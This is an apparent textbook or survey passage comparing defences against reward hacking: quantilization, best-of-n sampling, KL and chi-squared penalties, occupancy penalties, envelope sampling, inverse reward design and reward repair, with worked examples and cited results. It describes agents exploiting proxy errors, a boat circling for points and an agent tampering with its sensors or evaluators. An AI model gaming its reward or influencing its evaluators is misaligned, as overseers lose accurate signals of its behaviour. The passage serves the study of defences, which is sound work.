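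Suppose there are two states with rewards of 0 or 1, and at most one of them corrupts what the agent observes. From either state, the agent observes that the first is worth 0 and the second 1. The agent can be sure this is true, because any other pair of rewards would mean that both states corrupted what it observed. An ordinary agent would observe only each state's own reward, 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Either observation might be false, so three possibilities would remain: both states are worth 0, both are worth 1, or both observations are right.

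More generally, the agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2m different states. In the second case, the majority report is correct. If m = 3 and the agent observes a reward from seven states, at most three reports are wrong and the other four agree. Everitt and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the agent learns the true rewards in finite expected time and the Bayesian agent's average regret falls to zero. Decoupled feedback can thus remove the loss from corruption, whereas quantilization only limits it.

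They judge that two kinds of training could realistically meet the conditions. In one, people carefully evaluate situations while the agent is back in the laboratory, where its sensors are reliable. In the other, the agent learns values from stories, which it can hear in many places and which can describe almost any situation.

Learning from a person's actions is less secure, because those actions mostly reveal the value of states close to the current one. An agent that misperceives people in one state might conclude that they want to stay there, and it may never leave if no evidence from other states contradicts this.

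The majority vote works because the error is assumed to depend on where the agent is when it receives the information, not on the state the information describes. This assumption fits a broken sensor better than a mistake in people's judgement. If evaluators all overrate the same confident but wrong answer, they will do so wherever the agent asks them, and even a thousand reports will all contain the same false reward. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that irrational behaviour and mistaken evaluations probably need different assumptions, and suggest quantilization where cross-checking isn't possible.

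The theory also assumes the corruption is fixed. An agent that can tamper with its own sensors, or influence the people who evaluate it, can increase the number of corrupt states, so a limit of m corrupt states that was right at the start of training could be wrong by the end. Everitt and colleagues leave open both this case and whether quantilization gives a stronger guarantee when the conditions for decoupled feedback nearly hold.

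## KL penalties, best-of-n sampling and reward repair

Language model developers rarely use quantilizers. They usually draw several outputs and keep the one with the highest reward, or train with a penalty that grows as the model moves away from a base model D. Both methods keep behaviour close to D, but in different senses, so they protect against different errors in the reward.

### Best-of-n sampling

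Best-of-n sampling can return an output x only if x is among its n draws from D, which happens with probability at most n × D(x). No output is therefore more than n times as likely as under D, so the quantilizer's bound applies with q = 1/n. If the hidden cost averages k under D, it averages at most nk under best-of-n.

A quantilizer gets a higher proxy return than best-of-n sampling for the same bound. In the earlier example of a thousand equally likely plans with proxy returns spread evenly from 0 to 100, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 averages 95. Best-of-10 averages 91, because about 35 per cent of the time none of its ten draws comes from the top tenth of plans. With k = 1, the best guaranteed value is 81 for best-of-n (at n = 9) and 85.9 for a quantilizer.

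*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that log n − (n − 1)/n, the formula Gao and colleagues used for the KL divergence of best-of-n, is an upper bound. For n = 1,000, it gives 5.9 nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. The cap on each output's probability protects much better against bad outputs than a KL limit of 5.9 nats would. Suppose one output in a million under D is disastrous. Best-of-1,000 returns a disastrous output at most once in 1,000 times, while another policy with a KL divergence of 5.9 nats could do so 48 per cent of the time.

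### KL penalties

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually maximises

E_π[U] − λ × KL(π, D)

where λ is the weight of the penalty and KL(π, D) is the average of log(π(x)/D(x)) over the outputs x of the trained policy π. The best policy is

π*(x) = D(x) × e^(U(x)/λ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To check this, use the formula to replace U(x) with λ log(π*(x)/D(x)) + λ log Z. The objective becomes λ log Z − λ KL(π, π*), which is highest when π equals π*.

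This policy multiplies the probability of x by e^(U(x)/λ)/Z, a factor with no fixed cap. In the thousand-plan example, λ = 10 makes the top plan ten times as likely, just as a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would. But if a glitch raises one plan's score to 1,000, always choosing that plan gives a KL divergence of log 1,000 ≈ 6.9. The penalty is 69 points, far less than the plan's score, so the best policy chooses the glitched plan almost every time. The quantilizer uses only the ranking of the plans, so it chooses the glitched plan one time in 100.

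Rare disasters are cheap under a KL penalty. Raising the probability of a disaster from one in a million to 1 per cent, and lowering everything else in proportion, has a KL divergence of

0.01 × log(10,000) + 0.99 × log(0.99) = 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats

This change multiplies the risk by ten thousand, but its KL divergence is less than half the 0.19 nats that the formula gives for picking the better of two outputs. The best policy will make this change if the proxy scores the disaster about 9.2λ higher than everything else.

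### Chi-squared penalties

The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

χ²(π, D) = E_π[π(x)/D(x)] − 1

For the same disaster, it is about 0.01 × 10,000 = 100. (Some papers define it as half of this.) Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give the best policy under a chi-squared penalty, which is

π(x) = D(x) × max{0, (U(x) − c)/λ}

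where c makes the probabilities add up to one. The multiplier rises in a straight line with the score rather than exponentially, so an inflated score has less effect.

The next table compares four methods on the thousand plans. Each of the two penalties uses the λ that makes the top plan ten times as likely as it is under D. The last column shows the results with the same settings when a glitch gives one plan a score of 1,000.

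| Method | Average proxy return | Guaranteed value for k = 1 | Chance of choosing the glitched plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 95 | 85 | 1% |
| Chi-squared penalty | 93 | 83 | 46% |
| Best-of-10 | 91 | 81 | 1% |
| KL penalty | 90 | 80 | Nearly 100% |

The four methods differ little unless the glitch is present. Both penalties then give the plan far more weight because its score is so high, while a quantilizer or best-of-n weights it like any other top-ranked plan.

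A limit on chi-squared divergence does bound the hidden cost C, but it requires a stronger assumption than a quantilizer:

E_π[C] ≤ √((1 + χ²) × E_D[C²])

The designer has to bound the average squared cost under D, which gives rare, enormous costs much more weight than the plain average k does. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a chi-squared divergence of 9 and makes a one-in-a-million disaster at most ten times as likely. Another policy with the same divergence could make it about 3,000 times as likely. If the disaster accounts for all of k, the expected hidden cost could be about 3,000k under that policy, compared with at most 10k under the quantilizer.

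### When a KL limit is enough

*Catastrophic Goodhart* examines which reward errors a KL limit can control. The proxy return is U = V + X, where V is the intended value and X is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that X exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. With such errors, a policy can reach any average proxy return at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference distribution D.

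The proof uses a policy that makes errors above a high threshold t happen with probability c/t. Each of these errors is larger than t, so the average proxy return rises by about c or more. For example, suppose an error above x has probability 1/x² under D. Errors above 1,000 then occur one time in a million, and making them occur 1 per cent of the time raises the average proxy return by about 20, with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. Making errors above a million occur one time in 100,000 gives the same gain with a KL divergence of only 0.00015 nats. The policy then behaves like D almost all the time, so its intended value hardly changes unless V is heavy-tailed too.

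When the error is light-tailed, exploiting it still requires substantial KL divergence at higher thresholds. If the error exceeds x with probability e^(−x), raising the average error by 10 with this method takes about 10 nats, whether the threshold is a thousand or a million. For any light-tailed error, a limit on KL divergence also limits how far the average error can rise.

If the error X is also independent of the intended value V, a KL penalty works well. The multiplier e^((V+X)/λ) splits into e^(V/λ) × e^(X/λ), so the policy favours high intended value exactly as much as if it had been trained on V. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that when V has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the expected intended value without limit.

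Its tests of real reward models mostly found light tails. In one test, two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B, scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the units of text a model processes). In another, Starling scored 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except that Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring text found an input that scored 1.9 points above the average, but Llama was so unlikely to write it that producing it 1 per cent of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02 points.

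These tests don't show that a KL penalty makes current training safe. They covered only two models and a tiny part of the possible text, and they measured the tails of the scores, which suggest that the errors are light-tailed but don't prove it. The assumption that errors are independent of true value is a bigger problem. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, the gold score fell under strong optimisation, which independent light-tailed errors can't explain. *Catastrophic Goodhart* suggests that outputs with large errors also tend to be worse, and concludes that something other than the KL penalty must explain much of the success of training on human feedback.

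Capping the reward would rule out heavy tails, but the cap can introduce a new error. If a stock-trading agent's reward counts profits and losses only up to some limit, the agent has no reason to prefer a loss at that limit to a much larger one.

### Correlated proxies

Limiting how far each action departs from the base policy is not enough when small changes add up over many steps. Laidlaw and colleagues show that, in a simulator of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step stays close to it in its actions but leaves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. They therefore penalise the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures.

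Their guarantee assumes that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation r under the base policy. Let ΔU and ΔV be the changes in average proxy and true reward per step when the agent switches from the base policy to π, each in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

ΔV ≥ (1/r) × [ΔU − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

as long as π never enters a combination that the base policy never visits. If the bracket is positive, the new policy must be better than the base policy. The agent can always make the bracket zero by keeping the base policy, so a policy that maximises it can't be worse by the true reward. A higher correlation allows a weaker penalty.

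The can-collecting robot shows how conservative the rule is. The proxy, which has no rescue penalty, has a correlation of 0.96 with the true reward under the base policy, which searches one time in ten when the charge is low. Switching to constant searching gives ΔU = 0.18 and χ² = 5.8, so the bracket is 0.18 − 0.66 = −0.48. The formula guarantees a true return of only 8.6, close to the actual 8.75. No other policy has a positive bracket either, so the robot keeps the base policy and its return of 13.4. The rule therefore prevents the switch to constant searching, but it also excludes the best policy, which has a return of 13.8.

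To estimate the divergence in larger environments, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish the agent's situations from those of the base policy. They compared several penalties in five environments. The table gives median true rewards over five training runs. Reward scales differ between rows.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
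|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Policies trained without a penalty did far worse than the base policy in every environment. The occupancy penalty recovered most of the possible gain in the traffic and insulin tasks but missed most of it in the epidemic task. In the tomato-watering grid, training with the penalty scored higher than training on the true reward. For the chatbot, each reply is a single step, so penalties on actions and occupancy are the same. Its "true" reward was a larger reward model, which Laidlaw and colleagues did not train on because they found that strong optimisation could exploit it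 too.

The table shows each method at the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward, which a designer can't observe. In practice, the formula suggests a weight, but the designer has to estimate r to use it. The chi-squared occupancy penalty also makes choosing a weight easier, because it did well over a wider range of weights than penalties on actions did.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead train against the worst true reward that has correlation r with the proxy. The true reward then has one part that follows the proxy, with weight r, and another that is uncorrelated with it, with weight √(1 − r²). In the worst case, the uncorrelated part falls as far as the change in occupancy permits:

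ΔV ≥ r × ΔU − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − ΔU²)

For the robot that always searches, this gives 8.75, which is its actual return. The match is exact because the base policy visits only three state-action pairs, which leaves little freedom in the worst case.

The tighter and looser bounds identify the same policies as safe. Rearranging either formula shows that it guarantees an improvement exactly when ΔU exceeds √((1 − r²) × χ²). The two methods can still choose different policies because each ranks policies by a different lower limit.

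Liu and colleagues report that their method achieves higher worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method across several environments. This is partly because their method maximises worst-case return, but they also report higher average reward and less variation over a wide range of correlations. They add a version for true rewards that are weighted sums of known features, which lets the designer see which weights would do the most damage.

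Neither guarantee covers situations the base policy never visits. For example, a correlation measured on ordinary driving provides no information about the reward for driving on the pavement if nobody in the data does it.

### What happens as n grows

Huang and colleagues analyse how much intended value best-of-n loses compared with a good policy π*. They measure the reward model's error by ε, the square root of its average squared error under D. They also use a coverage number K, the average of π*(x)/D(x) over the outputs of π*, which is high when D rarely produces the outputs that π* favours. For rewards between 0 and 1, leaving out constants and a logarithm, the loss is at most about

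K/n + √n × ε

The first term falls with n because more draws are more likely to include a good output. The second grows because best-of-n can make an output up to n times as likely, which multiplies the average squared error by up to n. With K = 10 and ε = 0.01, each term is 0.1 at n = 100. At n = 10,000, the first term is 0.001 but the second is 1, so the bound allows the loss of all intended value.

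Huang and colleagues construct cases where the loss comes close to this bound, growing almost like √n × ε. They also prove that no choice of n can guarantee a loss smaller than about ε^(2/3). The best guarantee any method can give is about √K × ε, which they reach with a chi-squared penalty applied when the model answers a prompt, without retraining. The algorithm draws outputs from D and accepts each with a probability proportional to the multiplier in the chi-squared formula. Once n is large enough, more draws only make this sampling more accurate, while λ limits the optimisation.

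In one of their experiments on grade-school mathematics problems, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, while the chi-squared method's levelled off. Setting λ for the best guarantee requires knowing K and ε, which developers usually don't. But a developer who has found a good λ can add computing power without retuning n.

Adding noise to the scores is another way to keep a large n from doing harm. *Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) adds it to protect the people whose judgements trained the reward model, since best-of-n outputs can reveal something about those judgements. The method draws the noise from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer right tail, and returns the output with the highest noisy score. No output becomes more than n times as likely as under D. As n grows, the policy approaches the best policy under a KL penalty, with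 λ equal to the scale of the noise.

When reward errors are normally distributed, the average overstatement settles at the error variance divided by the noise scale as n increases, while under ordinary best-of-n it keeps growing. Jain and colleagues say that privacy doesn't weaken the alignment guarantee when it requires no more noise than alignment does. For a reward error of 0.35 and a coverage of 2, their formula gives a best noise scale of 0.25. If the privacy rule requires less noise, the designer still needs the full 0.25 for the best guarantee, because too little noise allows more exploitation. The guarantee depends on normal errors, which are light-tailed, and Huang and colleagues note that a KL penalty can fall short of the best possible guarantee in general.

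### Choosing which outputs to check

All these limits leave the proxy unchanged. A designer who can obtain some expert judgements can also use them to correct the proxy before training. Samples from D are a natural choice for experts to judge, but they rarely include the unusual outputs that optimisation may select.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) proposes "envelope sampling" instead. This method chooses a sample of outputs for experts to see, giving more weight to those that could become likely if KL-penalised training optimised some reward function within a certain distance of the current automated judge. In practice, the method samples from a model optimised against the current judge and gives extra weight to the outputs that this model rarely produces.

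In the paper's simplest example, the base model usually gives a good output but can also give K different bad ones, all of which the judge overrates. Each expert label corrects the judge's score for only one output. If K = 100 and the bad outputs have a total probability of 0.001, the paper's theorem implies that even with about 50,000 labelled samples from the base model, the trained model will almost certainly give bad outputs at least 15 per cent of the time. Envelope sampling needs about 1,900 labels to find all 100 bad outputs with 99 per cent probability.

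Real judges can generalise from one correction to similar outputs, so the advantage may be smaller in practice. Still, in experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), correcting the judge on envelope samples reduced reward hacking, while correcting it on base-model samples left the hacking in place. The theory assumes that the true reward is close to the judge's score, which Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge usually can't be verified. If the judge is badly wrong about a rare kind of output, and training against the judge makes that output rarer still, the envelope may give it too little weight.

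### Treating the proxy as evidence

A proxy reward also contains information about what its designer wanted. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. In their model, the probability that a designer writes a particular proxy is proportional to

e^(β × true return in the training environment of the behaviour the proxy produces)

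where a higher β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then turns the proxy into a probability distribution over possible true rewards.

Suppose a designer tests a delivery robot on grass and dirt, and the robot later encounters lava. The proxy reward has no penalty for lava, but a reward with a heavy one would have produced the same behaviour during testing. The missing penalty is therefore no evidence that lava is harmless, and the robot should remain as uncertain about lava as it was before it received the proxy.

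The robot also has to plan with this uncertainty. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, and the robot can cross the lava in two steps or go round it in six. If it assigns a 10 per cent probability to crossing bringing an extra reward of −10, the expected return is −3 for crossing and −6 for going round, so a robot that maximises expected return crosses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot maximise its return under the worst of several plausible rewards. The return is then −12 for crossing and −6 for going round, so the robot goes round.

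"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in small grids where lava appeared only after the designer had written the reward. In the easier tests, the robot could recognise lava directly. In the harder ones, it had 50 numerical readings per cell, and the designer had fitted the proxy reward to readings from grass, dirt and the target. The robot entered lava less often with inverse reward design than when it optimised the proxy literally. Both methods did worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into one of the known terrain types, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

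Worst-case planning makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold, as well as bad ones. It also needs a baseline for comparing rewards. The best baseline in the experiments was the average situation from training, which leads an uncertain robot to seek familiar conditions. The robot then stays near known behaviour, as a quantilizer does, but that behaviour is what the proxy produced in training.

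The central assumption of *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) is that the proxy leads to approximately optimal behaviour in the training environment. This is doubtful for many hand-written rewards, such as those in Booth and colleagues' study for which the best policy failed the task. The method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features available to the robot, and it must repeatedly solve planning problems to infer the weights.

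### Repairing a reward from preferences

The method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* doesn't require the proxy to produce good behaviour anywhere. It keeps the designer's reward and learns a correction to add to it, in four repeated steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Collect trajectories from this policy and from a reference policy, which can be mediocre.
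3. Ask people which trajectory in each pair they prefer.
4. Fit the correction to all the preferences so far, and return to the first step.

Training therefore shows people the exploits. In the earlier boat race with 200 steps and no discounting, circling earned 40 points and finishing earned 16. If the reference policy finishes the race, people will prefer its trajectory, and the correction has to give finishing a higher total than circling.

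There are many ways to do that. The method discourages changes to the rewards of trajectories that the proxy already ranked correctly and, in wrongly ranked pairs, to the reward of the preferred trajectory. In the race, it would therefore tend to lower the reward for circling instead of raising the prize for finishing. This is sensible because a larger prize works only up to some episode length, whereas removing the reward for repeat hits on the same targets works at any length. The rule suits proxies that overrate bad behaviour, but the method weakens it over time in case the proxy has other faults.

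On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, the repaired rewards matched or outperformed the alternatives, including rewards learned from preferences alone, and needed far fewer preferences to reach good performance. The preferences in these experiments came from a formula based on the true reward, not from people. The formula assumes that judges compare summed rewards. This assumption fits human judgements of short segments poorly, so the method uses preferences between whole trajectories to reduce the mismatch. The repair works only if people can recognise the exploit.

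Where direct comparisons are missing, disagreement among value estimates or annotators can warn that a reward is unreliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces the weight of rewards where an ensemble of value estimates or a group of annotators disagree. This assumes that reward errors are large only where disagreement is large. Singha reports up to 93.6 per cent fewer reward-hacking incidents, but the annotators were simulated. Real annotators can all make the same mistake, which would produce no disagreement to trigger a discount.

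| Method | What it limits or corrects | What it assumes about the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilization | How many times likelier than under D any option becomes (at most 1/q) | Hidden cost is small on average under D |
| Best-of-n | The same ratio (at most n) | The same |
| KL penalty | The average logarithm of the ratio | Errors are light-tailed and, for reliable gains, independent of intended value |
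| Chi-squared penalty | The average ratio | The average squared error under D is small |
| Chi-squared occupancy penalty | The average ratio between shares of time | Proxy and true reward have a known positive correlation under the base policy |
| Robust version of the occupancy penalty | Loss under the worst reward with that correlation | The same |
| Envelope sampling | Errors on outputs that training could make likely | The true reward is close to the current judge |
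| Inverse reward design | Trust in the proxy outside its training environment | The proxy produces good behaviour in that environment |
| Reward repair | Errors that comparisons between trajectories reveal | People can recognise the exploits, and their preferences follow summed true reward |
| Uncertainty discounting | Rewards on which estimates or annotators disagree | Large errors come with disagreement |
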